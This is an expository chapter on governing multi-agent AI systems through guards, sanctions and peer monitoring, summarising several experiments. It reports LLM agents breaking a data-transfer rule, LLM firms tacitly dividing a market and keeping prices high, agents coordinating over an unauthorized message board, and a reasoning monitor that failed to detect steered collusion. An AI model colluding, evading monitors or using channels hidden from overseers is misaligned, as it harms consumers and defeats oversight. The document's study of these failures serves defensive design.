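The monitor that Albayaydh and Zhao placed between two negotiating agents returned any message that broke a firm rule, so the other side never received it. This is a form of *regimentation*, which means building a system so that a forbidden action cannot take effect. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) contrasts regimentation with enforcement, which responds to violations after they are detected. In *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used enforcement against market collusion, penalising agents without altering their decisions.

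Designers usually regiment an open system with a guard, a component between an agent and the system that checks each action before it takes effect. The guard needs the rules and the current state of the interaction, because a Yes is legal only after the auctioneer's announcement. It can check agents built by strangers because it doesn't need their code.

A protocol can get a similar result by making an act void, as Artikis does with a second request for the shared resource. Both methods work well for bids and grants, which exist only because the system recognises them. But the auctioneer can hand a bucket of fish to a favourite whether or not the system recognises the handover, unless the fish is behind a door that only the system can open.

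### Electronic institutions

According to Artikis and Pitt, electronic institutions grew out of an almost ethnographic study of the fish auction. In one early version, devices called interagents stood between the auction house and its buyers and sellers and physically blocked forbidden acts.

The designer of an electronic institution divides it into *scenes*, such as a meeting room where traders find one another and a trading room where they bid. Each scene's protocol is a diagram of states. An arrow from one state to the next specifies either a message that an agent in a given role may send or a time limit. It may also include conditions that depend on earlier messages. A second diagram shows which scenes agents in each role may move between.

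*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software that can run any institution specified in this way. An institution manager admits agents, a transition manager controls each passage between scenes, and a scene manager runs each scene. Every outside agent gets its own *governor*, a guard that handles all its communication with the institution. The agent only needs to be able to open a channel to its governor, so its builder can use any language or design.

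Their example is a market in which both buyers and sellers make offers. A buyer called BIGWire tries to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros.

1. BIGWire sends the demand to its governor.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager compares it with the messages that the protocol allows in the current state. A demand for 0 units fails one of the conditions.
4. The scene stays in the same state, no other trader receives the demand, and the governor tells BIGWire that the action failed.

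If the demand had been valid, the scene manager would have moved the scene to its next state and sent the message to the governors of the traders it was addressed to.

AMELI also lets an agent join or leave a scene only in states that the designer has marked for its role, and only if the number of agents in each role stays within set limits. The governor gives a newcomer the scene's current state and a list of its participants, which partly solves the problem of late arrival. An agent can also query its governor about its own unfulfilled obligations.

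The governor keeps track of debts by turning each norm into two rules. When a buyer accepts an offer, the first rule adds payment to the buyer's list of obligations. When the buyer pays, the second rule removes it. These rules don't make the buyer pay. A designer could prevent a buyer from leaving the scene while it owes money, but the buyer's program could still stop running and leave the debt unpaid.

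### Law-Governed Interaction

In AMELI, every message in a scene goes through one scene manager. In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu argue against central coordination in large open groups, because the coordinator becomes a bottleneck and its failure stops everyone. In their design, each member has a guard called a *controller*, and all the controllers in a group apply the same *law*, which determines what happens whenever a member sends or receives a message.

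Each controller also keeps a record about its member, such as the member's role or remaining budget, and the member cannot edit it. The law's decision may depend only on the present event and this local record, so a controller never has to contact another controller to reach a decision.

Minsky and Ungureanu illustrate this with a database that many clients share. Each query uses one unit of the client's budget. If a client with 3 units sends a query, its controller reduces the budget to 2 and forwards the query. If the client has no budget, no rule of the law applies, so the controller does nothing and the query never reaches the database. Clients may also give budget to one another. The giver's controller subtracts the amount and sends a message that causes the recipient's controller to add it, so no client can create budget for itself.

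Suppose BIGWire's market had a law that forwards a demand only if the number of units is above zero.

1. BIGWire sends its demand for 0 units to its controller.
2. The controller finds no rule that applies to the demand.
3. It forwards nothing. BIGWire gets no explanation either, unless the designer has written a rule that sends one.

A valid demand would travel to the recipient's controller together with a hash of the law, which is a short code computed from the law's text. That controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law. This prevents two members from interacting under different rules, so while a group is changing its law, members with the old version cannot communicate with those who have the new one. Such a change may therefore need the kind of convergence period that Serban and Minsky studied.

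Local records are enough for some rules that involve several agents. In the fish market, all the answers go to the auctioneer, so the auctioneer's controller can count them and forward a sale only if there was exactly one Yes. An auctioneer with two Yes answers could no longer sell to a favourite through the system. Bidder 1 would still not know how Bidder 2 had answered, but it would not need to if it trusted the controller.

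Other rules, such as a cap on the market's total sales for the day, require information from the whole group. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their design can enforce anything a central coordinator can, because a law can route every message through one agent. But routing messages this way brings back the bottleneck they wanted to avoid.

### Cost and trust

Minsky and Ungureanu estimated how much longer a message between agents on distant networks takes under different arrangements than when one agent sends it directly to the other.

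| Arrangement | Extra time per message |
|---|---|
| A controller on each member's own machine | 2% |
| One central coordinator | 100% |
| One remote controller shared by sender and receiver | 100% |
| Separate remote controllers for sender and receiver | 200% |

The estimates assume that a controller needs 1 millisecond to apply the law. The prototype needed 3.5 milliseconds, which would raise the first figure to about 7%. The paper also estimates that a central coordinator becomes congested at about 500 messages a second, while a group with *n* controllers can handle about 500*n* if its members are equally active.

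Running each controller on the member's own machine adds the least overhead but is the least suitable arrangement for strangers, because a member could tamper with its controller. Minsky and Ungureanu are mainly concerned with accidental violations, but where tampering is a risk, they recommend remote controllers run by a trusted authority. Somebody then has to certify the controllers and their host machines, and the controllers have to sign their messages. In the worst case, a message takes three times as long as without a guard. This delay hardly matters to an agent that spends a minute considering each offer, but it could matter a great deal in fast trading.

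Guards also have power over the agents they serve. Under Law-Governed Interaction, a law may have a controller alter a message in transit or attribute it to a different sender. In AMELI, whoever operates the institution can read every bid. Four rival banks would be unlikely to let one of them run the guards for all four, so they would need an outside operator, which could favour one bank or let its rules fall out of date. Regimentation therefore replaces trust in many unknown agents with trust in one operator or certifier, which is an improvement if the members can inspect its work.

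### The POLIS delegation experiment

Agents built on language models can read a rule, so a designer might put the rule in the prompt instead of building a guard. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares the two methods in an experiment from POLIS, a research programme on rules for multi-agent systems.

In each episode, a principal called Alpha owns a confidential file and has a task that needs a specialist. A planning agent can keep the work inside Alpha or send it to a specialist at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only if somebody approves the transfer or the agent first removes the sensitive content in an authorised way. The planning agent has at most six actions, and if a guard blocks one, the agent can try another. An ordinary program, not a language model, determines which actions take effect and whether they broke the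 rule.

Keeping the work inside Alpha was worth 10 points at first, then 8, 5 and 2, which made sending it to Beta more tempting. Sending it without approval was worth 10 points and sending it with approval was worth 9, so breaking the rule never earned more than one point above the best permitted choice.

Six fields of work, four levels of temptation and four types of scenario made 96 combinations. Abdullah X ran each combination with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. This gave 384 episodes for each of six treatments.

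| Treatment | Violations | Finished without a violation | Neither finished nor violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 | 6 |
| Concise prompt stating the rule | 27 | 349 | 8 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 | 19 |
| Detailed prompt that also shows the original permission | 7 | 359 | 18 |
| Guard that checks the local record | 22 | 358 | 4 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 | 17 |

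When there was no institution, the agents' instructions did not mention the restriction. The violation rate rose from zero to 20.8% as the internal route lost value.

No violations occurred with either the detailed prompt or the last guard. Agents with the detailed prompt never attempted a forbidden action. In 51 episodes, agents with the last guard did attempt one, and the guard blocked every attempt. The agent then found a permitted way to finish in 44 of those episodes and did not finish in the other 7. An agent can therefore still finish its work after an action is blocked, as long as it can choose again and has a permitted option left.

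The other guard applied the rule correctly but failed because it relied on a local record of permissions, which could drift from the original permission. All 22 of its violations occurred in the 96 episodes where the experiment had made such drift possible. The guard that checked the original permission had no violations in the same 96 scenarios. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral for 4. As with the bank monitor that accepted a planted transaction, a designer mainly needs to know who or what can change the record that the guard consults.

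A good guard is safer than a good prompt. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks in a separate test, the detailed prompt had a violation rate of 1.7%, while the better guard still had none. Even in the main test, the detailed prompt had 7 violations instead of 0 when it included the original permission. The 0 violations in 384 came from four models responding to one set of instructions, and are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. The guard prevents violations by design, provided that its record is correct and the agent cannot bypass it.

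Agents also scored lower with the prompt, averaging 6.24, compared with 6.78 with the better guard and 7.51 with no institution. The score includes small deductions, set by the researcher, for blocked or invalid actions, approvals and changes to the file, but the prompt's wording probably explains much of the gap. It required agents to use an internal route whenever one was available, even though this might be worth 2 points when an approved transfer was worth 9.

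The experiment is weaker evidence about open systems. The agents chose from a short list of actions in a structured workflow, only the planning agent made decisions, and nobody joined or left. The comparison between prompts and guards is also confounded because agents received different information. The detailed prompt explained that ordinary changes to a file leave its restrictions in place, while agents under the local guard were told which record the guard checked. The four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Three more expensive models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern in a smaller test of the hardest cases. They committed violations in 13.9% of episodes under the local guard and in none under the detailed prompt or the better guard.

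A second experiment in the paper tested a hard limit on requests. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the system cut any request above 30 down to 30. Abdullah X counted how often agents that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30. When they pursued their own payoff, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 if the limit was hidden, and 7 were if the agents could see it. When they pursued the group's welfare, showing them the limit raised the number from 2 to 16. Telling the agents to request only what the task needed brought both figures to zero. The effect is small, but it shows that a published limit can encourage some agents to take more than they need. A guard will allow these requests because they are within the limit.

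### Changing the agents but keeping the guard

If regimentation works as intended, its guarantees should hold however the agents behave. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this in a simulated settlement whose inhabitants draw water and mine ore. A ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the simulated world, then accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

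The researchers disabled parts of the agents' programs, shut agents down mid-task, replaced them all with agents run by a language model, and gave them false information from a source they trusted. The amount of work the agents completed changed a lot, but the ledger's guarantees held in every run. In particular, it never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that work was complete. The language-model agents alone made 2,581 claims of completed work, and none were false.

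In each run with trusting agents, the false information led them to waste about 900 actions. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts, so its record stayed correct, but the agents still lost the time they spent on them. When several agents wanted the same thing, the original agents also retried about 41 times after being refused, whereas the language-model agents gave up. In an open system, such persistence could overload a shared guard. Law-Governed Interaction has an advantage here because a law can limit how often each member sends messages, and a member that sends too many mainly congests its own controller.

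These results are encouraging for accidents and bad information, but Marsden and colleagues did not test an agent that was trying to get around the ledger. The ledger also had access to the true state of its world, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. A client that receives the status "completed" over A2A usually has no comparable record.

### Acts that a guard cannot produce

A guard can stop a bidder from sending an illegal message, but it cannot make the bidder pay. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider identified which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. A mechanism that can only halt the system can enforce only policies whose violation happens at a definite moment, because it has to step in just before. "Never sell the fish twice" is such a policy, but a duty to pay with no deadline is not.

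A deadline fixes the moment of violation but does not enable a guard to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. If a buyer must pay within an hour and does nothing, the violation occurs when the hour runs out, and a guard can observe the passage of time but cannot stop it.

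Law-Governed Interaction gets around this in some cases by having the controller act for the agent. In a refined version of the database example, a client that makes no query for ten seconds has to return its budget, and if it doesn't, its controller returns the budget for it. This works because the budget is only an entry in the controller's record. If bidders in a fish market handed over their money before bidding, a controller could likewise pay the auctioneer 40 as soon as the fish arrived. But a guard can fulfil a duty only with what it already holds, so no controller could deliver the fish or translate a contract.

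It has the same difficulty checking whether statements are true. AMELI could reject BIGWire's demand for 0 units because the error was in the message. If an auctioneer says that three-day-old fish is fresh, the message may still be valid. A guard could check the claim if it had a reliable record of the boat's landing time, but no such record exists for most statements about quality or intentions.

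### Justified exceptions

Sometimes an agent ought to break a rule. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency, and counts the inability to allow for such cases as a drawback of regimentation. The vaccination campaign could have the same problem. Suppose ten thawed doses will spoil in an hour and no eligible patient can come in. Staff might sensibly offer them to anyone nearby, but a guard that enforced the eligibility rules would block the bookings and the doses would be wasted.

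A designer can provide for exceptions, as the POLIS experiment did by letting agents ask for approval. This works if the approver answers in time, but a clinic with an hour left may not be able to wait. The designer can also let an agent override the guard by giving a reason, which the system records for later review. The guard then no longer prevents violations, so the system has to rely on penalties for agents that abuse the override.

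Artikis and Pitt consider regimentation rarely desirable as a general strategy, because a rigid system may discourage agents from joining and a faulty device may let violations through. They prefer to have sanctions available as well. Their objection is persuasive for rules with many reasonable exceptions, such as deadlines. It is much weaker for the confidential file in the POLIS experiment, because a fine cannot undo the disclosure once Beta has read the file. Blocking makes most sense where a violation would be hard to undo and an agent with a good reason to break the rule can wait for approval.

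### Channels outside the guard

A guard controls only the channels it mediates. Two bidders could agree by private message to keep the price down, and every bid they then sent through their governors would still be valid. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorized.

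Minsky and Ungureanu accept this limit. Joining a group is voluntary in their design, and the law covers only messages that members send through their controllers. An agent must submit to the law only if it wants something it cannot get elsewhere, such as answers from a database that rejects queries sent any other way. A designer should therefore put the guard in front of whatever the agents want. If the market keeps the fish in a locked store and releases it only after a valid sale, an auctioneer that privately promises a bucket to a favoured buyer cannot deliver it.

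## Punishing violations after the fact

Locking the store can stop an auctioneer from giving fish to a favourite, but it can't make the auctioneer bring fish. A market can enforce a duty like this only by imposing a sanction after a violation. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues call this approach *regulation*, as opposed to regimentation, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*.

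Sanctions also suit rules that nobody can check in advance. A buyer may learn that a fish is rotten only after cutting it open. Other violations consist of a pattern over time. If two firms gradually stop making each other's main product, they have divided the market, but each month's production plan is an ordinary business decision that a guard would have to allow.

A third use is for rules with justified exceptions, because an agent in an emergency can act first and explain later. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to program this, using an example in which Alice has three seconds to complete a task.

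1. If she misses the deadline, the program looks for a record that she is in an emergency. If it finds none, it creates a fine of 20.
2. A second norm obliges Bob to collect the fine within two seconds, multiplied by a factor that is 10 in the example, so Alice owes 200.
3. If Bob fails to collect it, the program creates a sanction that removes Bob from the system.

The third step matters because the program only determines which sanctions are due, and somebody else has to carry them out. The exception in the first step fails if Alice can write to the record of emergencies herself.

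### Types of sanction and who can impose them

| Sanction | Effect on the violator | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Has to undo the harm or pay for it | The victim can ask, but somebody with power over the violator may have to insist |
| Fine | Loses money beyond the cost of repair | Whoever controls the violator's payments |
| Suspension | Cannot act for a fixed period | The system's operator |
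| Exclusion | Cannot return | The operator, or the other members if they all refuse to deal with the violator |
| Published blame | May lose future business | Any member |

A violator may have to repair the damage as well as be punished. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) formalises this distinction with the example of an agent that throws a can in a plaza. Throwing the can may break one norm and the resulting litter another, and the duty to repair and the punishment can come from different norms. Operators of software agents can also impose sanctions that have no close human equivalent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists cutting off an agent's communication channels, its access to shared memory or its use of certain tools.

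Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions by purpose. A fine is meant to influence the violator's next choice, whereas a suspension temporarily removes the choice, so it works even on an agent that ignores fines. They also distinguish sanctions that the violator notices from those it doesn't. A customer who quietly stops buying from a careless seller avoids retaliation, but the seller may never connect the lost business with what it did wrong.

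Members often have better information than an operator about whether a sanction is deserved. In another of Nardin and colleagues' examples, three neighbours, Mary, John and Joseph, agree to sell at least 350 kilowatt-hours of solar power each. A broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if together they deliver at least 1,000, and $0.02 otherwise. Mary's panel fails because she neglected its maintenance. If she delivers nothing, John and Joseph earn $7.00 each instead of $17.50, so compensating them would cost her $21. John lets it go because Mary has been reliable in the past. Joseph, who has never dealt with her before, tells others that she is unreliable.

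This flexibility works better among agents that know each other than among strangers. An agent that doesn't know which member it will face can't predict the penalty for a violation, and members may be lenient with friends. A published scale of penalties is more predictable, although it will sometimes punish an agent that deserved another chance.

### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a violation, the monitor catches it with probability *q*, and it then loses *L*. Its expected profit from the violation is *g* − *qL*, so an agent that weighs costs will comply if

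*g* ≤ *qL*

With *g* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, *L* must be at least 20. If the monitor catches only one violation in ten, *L* must be at least 100.

*L* includes everything the agent loses when caught. If the market makes it hand back the 10 it gained, a further fine of 10 is enough. Without the fine, *L* = 10, which deters the agent only if the monitor catches every violation. *L* is also limited, because a market can take only what it can reach, and an agent that can leave easily has less to lose.

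Likewise, *g* should include everything the agent gains before the sanction takes effect. An agent that gains 10 a round for five rounds before being punished has gained 50, so with *q* = 0.5 the loss would have to be 100.

A fixed fine can deter an agent from breaking a rule, but it gives an agent that overcharges anyway no reason to overcharge less, because the fine is the same regardless of the amount. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes a model by the economist Harrington in which a cartel risks detection while it raises its prices. In this model, fixed fines alone do not affect the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and they lower it further as the multiple of damages or the chance of detection rises.

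False convictions weaken deterrence. If the monitor also convicts a compliant agent with probability *f*, compliance has an expected cost of *fL*, and the condition becomes

*g* ≤ (*q* − *f*)*L*

With *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, *L* has to rise from 20 to 25. If a market convicted agents at the detection and false-alarm rates of Kekatos and colleagues' general rules, 70.1% and 29.3%, *L* would have to be about 24.5, and an honest agent would lose an average of about 7.2 per transaction to false convictions. An agent that earned 5 from an honest transaction would do better to stay out of the market. Raising *L* would increase the loss, so a market with many false alarms needs to improve its evidence before raising fines.

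All of this assumes that the agent weighs costs. A language model whose prompt never mentions fines may not, and a fine can then work only through the agent's principal. Telling the violator what the fine is for also helps. According to Nardin and colleagues, Andrighetto and Villatoro found that a penalty was more effective when it also signalled to the violator that a norm existed and that others expected agents to respect it.

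### Evidence, appeal and the courts

A sanction that could do more harm to an innocent agent should require stronger evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a scheme called RAILS that writes this principle into the contract. The contract specifies acceptance criteria and a minimum grade of evidence for each obligation, and nobody may settle a financially significant claim on weaker evidence.

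Payments between agents already produce fairly strong evidence of what a person authorised. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a person signs the exact shopping cart if present, or a more general instruction with limits if away. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that these signatures don't show that the cart matched what the person asked for. If someone asks for size 42 shoes and approves a cart containing size 44 without noticing, every signature is still valid. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds that these signed documents prove authorisation but do not themselves define reimbursement or a way to resolve disputes.

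The parties can fill this gap by naming an arbitrator in advance. Nardin and colleagues describe a 2002 design by Daskalopulu and colleagues in which both parties to a contract keep a diagram of its obligations. If they disagree about whether one has met an obligation, each submits evidence to an arbitrator agent, which weighs it and proposes how to return the contract to its normal course. If no solution exists, the contract ends and the parties may go to court.

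More recent proposals differ mainly in who decides. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), software retrieves the records, checks that nobody has altered them, and compares them with a list of rules. A program on a blockchain then records the outcome and changes the violator's permissions. This should work for clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool, but it would be a poor way to judge the quality of a report.

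*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses people instead. In its fictional example, an agent delays a payment of €340,000, and a panel of three has 72 hours to rule on the decision. The panel finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly. It relies on a certified record of the agent's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than it looks, because certification can prove that a model produced a piece of text but not that the text explains what the model did. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers steered agents towards collusion or competition, and another language model that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the difference.

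Appeals to people are also slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts for valuable transactions name arbitrators, standards of evidence and a period for cancellation, but notes that these measures work only at human speed. A market could suspend an agent at once and hold its fine until the appeal is over, which would limit the harm a guilty agent can do and the loss to an innocent one.

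Courts can enforce an ordinary contract against a known principal, but they are less able to act when the violation is a pattern that nobody agreed to. Competition law in the major economies punishes firms that agree to fix prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement, is largely legal, partly because lawmakers thought that people could rarely sustain it. Language-model agents can sustain it without exchanging a message, so there may be no conspiracy for a plaintiff to prove. A marketplace can set stricter rules than the law and penalise tacit collusion itself.

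### The Institutional AI market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such rules in a simulated Cournot market, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. In every round, both firms choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as their total output of it rises. Each firm has one product it can make for $40 a unit and another that costs it $50, and the $40 product is different for each firm. The firms can't send each other messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes from round to round. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that firms like these divide the market, each taking the product it makes more cheaply.

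The researchers scored market division with two measures.

- *Concentration* is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of a product. It is 0.5 if two firms share the product equally and 1 if one firm sells all of it.
- *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean.

They compared both with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing its own output alone. The *excess* is the difference from the equilibrium value, divided by that value. With Lin and colleagues' demand figures, each firm at equilibrium makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, which gives a concentration of 0.537. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, concentration is 1 and the excess is (1 − 0.537) / 0.537 = 0.86, which falls in the highest of five tiers.

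| Tier | Specialisation excess | | Concentration excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | 0 or less | and | 0 or less |
| 1, mild | Above 0 | or | Above 0 |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | or | Above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | or | Above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | or | Above 0.80 |

A run can also reach the top two tiers with somewhat lower values if both measures are high.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, an outside controller enforced a public graph of states, sanctions and ways to regain good standing.

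1. After each round, an ordinary program looks for four signs in the market figures: both firms changing output sharply in the same direction, their outputs staying unusually close for several rounds, high concentration, and high specialisation.
2. If a sign crosses its threshold, the program opens a case. The controller can then move a firm from *active* to *warning*, from there to *fined*, and finally to *suspended*. It can make only the moves that the graph allows.
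3. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
4. Two rounds of recovery earn the firm a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.
5. Before each decision, both firms read a notice stating their own status, their rival's status and how to recover.

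The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms ran the same model in three markets and different models in another three. Each market had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Public graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
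| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the higher firm's specialisation excess | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six line-ups. The prohibition had no reliable effect, lowering the tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

The fines were large enough to deter a firm that weighed costs. At the demand figures above, a firm earns about $1,444 a round in equilibrium and $1,800 if both firms make only their cheaper product, in the most profitable quantity. The gain is $356 and the lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630, so such a firm should comply if its chance of a fine each round is above about 56%.

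Yet the graph did not deter the firms from the start. The controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and still had no clean rounds, although its penalty rate had reached 100% of profits. The graph seems to have worked mainly by correcting firms after they began to divide the market.

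The result is impressive but narrower than the word "collusion" suggests, because the tiers measure how firms divide products, not what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That counts as severe, yet with 85 units of each product on sale, buyers would pay $57.50, less than the equilibrium price of $63.33. The program that triggered the sanctions also used the same two measures that determined the score, concentration and specialisation, and the notices told firms to diversify. The experiment therefore shows that firms changed the behaviour the controller penalised, but it is weaker evidence that they competed harder.

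The researchers were also testing their own framework. They chose its fines and credits in pilot runs, but fixed these settings before collecting the reported results. The market had two firms, neither of which could leave, and no new firm could enter. In an open market, a firm facing a 100% fine might disappear. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that interventions like this one act on collusion while it is forming, so they do not show whether sanctions would break up an established arrangement.

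### Why a written rule worked in one experiment and failed in another

In the POLIS delegation experiment, a detailed prompt was enough to prevent violations in all 384 episodes. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in a companion paper to the market study that capable agents may treat written rules as non-binding when the rules conflict with their goals, so designers should change what the agents gain and lose. Three differences between the experiments could explain the results.

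One explanation is *incentives*. In POLIS, an agent lost at most one point out of ten by obeying the rule. In the market, a firm could earn about a quarter more than its equilibrium profit by dividing the products. Garra's experiment supports this explanation. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Under the prompt that stressed long-run profitability, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A written warning reduced such pricing but did not end it. When Garra changed the firms' payoffs to include the damages they could expect to pay, prices came close to the competitive level. Adding an active third firm that priced at random lowered them further, so attracting a new competitor may sometimes work better than raising fines.

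However, changing incentives has limits. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that penalties after the fact require observable violations, and that reasoning agents can sustain tacit collusion without leaving evidence to act on. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) kept the agents fixed, varied only the rules, and found that the same rule about who bears a loss can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

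*Clarity* is another difference. The detailed POLIS prompt specified a single forbidden act and what the agent should do instead. The market prohibition banned a pattern that depends on both firms' output over many rounds, and gave no figure for how much specialisation was too much. It also instructed each firm to maximise its own profit, the goal that had led the firms to divide the market. Abdullah X provides the best evidence that clarity matters on its own. With the payoffs unchanged, there were 27 violations under a concise statement of the rule and none under the detailed one.

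The third difference is repeated play. A POLIS episode was short and had one decision-maker, whereas the market firms met the same rival round after round, so each could learn that leaving the other's product alone was profitable. A firm might obey a prohibition in the first round and drift into market division by the twentieth without ever making a decision that looked like a violation.

Clarity probably explains more of the gap than Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow. Under their graph, firms faced fines but also received a notice every round stating whether they had a problem and how to fix it. The two experiments also used different models, and neither varied incentives, clarity and repetition separately. Adding a fourth condition to the market experiment, with the same notices every round but the fines set to zero, would help separate these factors. If market division fell almost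 as far as it did with fines, a marketplace could rely mostly on clear and timely warnings, which harm innocent agents much less than fines do.

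## Paying members to monitor one another

Warnings and fines both depend on somebody noticing the violation, which takes effort. The operator of a large system may be unable to afford its own monitor. It could pay members to watch one another and recover the cost from fines, but offenders who can leave and return under another name may never pay. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme that needs neither a budget nor fines. Members fund the monitoring through the fees they pay to use the system, in tokens that are worthless outside it. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) restates the scheme and strengthens its defences against collusion.

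### Tokens for posting and checking

Their example is a website whose members post content under rules against copyrighted images and abusive comments. Each post goes through four steps.

1. The system picks a member at random to submit a post. The author signs it and pays one token to another randomly chosen member.
2. The author asks for volunteers to check the post. Every member with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers, and a lottery picks one of them as the monitor.
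3. If the monitor finds no violation, the post appears on the site and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post, and a randomly chosen member with enough tokens pays the monitor a reward.

An author gains 1 unit of utility when their post appears, and a monitor loses a smaller amount, α, for each check. Tokens have no value of their own, but a member needs one to post.

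Having a bystander pay the reward avoids two problems. If the post's author had to pay it, members could post only if they held enough tokens for both the fee and a possible reward. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards, the number of tokens in circulation would fall during a run of compliant posts and rise during a run of violations. Payments between members keep that number constant.

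A member that volunteers only when it has fewer than *k* tokens is using a *threshold strategy*. It wants enough tokens to post when its turn comes, but each extra token is less useful because it will take longer to spend, while every check takes the same effort. The best threshold depends on the other members. If many of them volunteer, chances to earn are rare, so a larger reserve makes sense.

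The system stops working if it has too few tokens, because members often cannot pay when their turn to post comes. It also stops working if it has too many, because everybody has reached the threshold and nobody volunteers. Suppose there are 1,000 members and the threshold *k* is 5. Someone is certain to volunteer as long as fewer than 4,996 tokens exist, because the author needs one token and the other 999 members would need five each to sit out. The system works best just below this limit, where members nearly always have a token to post, but monitoring collapses once the average balance reaches the threshold. The designer has to choose the number of tokens carefully, because adding tokens also lowers the threshold that members choose.

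### Accidental violations

Suppose first that members break the rule only by mistake, in a share *b* of their posts. Alechina and colleagues set the reward for finding a bad post at 1/*b* tokens. If one post in five is bad, the reward is 5 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post.

They prove that if there are enough members and the members are patient enough, some threshold above zero makes this an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no member can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating alone. In this equilibrium, a monitor checks every post, and no bad post ever appears because the model assumes that checks never miss a violation.

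In another equilibrium, *k* is zero and nobody checks anything. An operator could steer members away from it by publishing the intended threshold and threatening to close the site if monitoring stops. Monitoring is worthwhile if each violation does more harm than (*b* + α)/*b* times the value of a post, which is 1.5 times when *b* = 0.2 and α = 0.1.

### Why some deliberate violations must escape

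Now suppose members choose whether to break the rule, and a bad post is worth κ > 1 to its author if it appears. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium then has perfect enforcement.

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which monitors caught every bad post.
2. A bad post would earn its author 0 and a good one would earn 1, so nobody would submit a bad post.
3. Monitors would then never find a violation. A check would cost α and earn nothing, so nobody would check. As the 2016 version adds, a volunteer would do better to claim that it had checked.
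4. With nobody checking, a bad post would earn κ, which is more than 1. Members would therefore submit bad posts and get away with it, which contradicts the first step.

Paying monitors for every check, whatever it finds, would not solve the problem, because they would have a reason to take part but no reason to check carefully (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*).

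The alternative is to check some posts and tolerate some violations. Suppose the system orders a check with probability *p*, and decides only after the author has submitted the post. A bad post gets through with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth (1 − *p*)κ on average. Authors are indifferent between good and bad posts when

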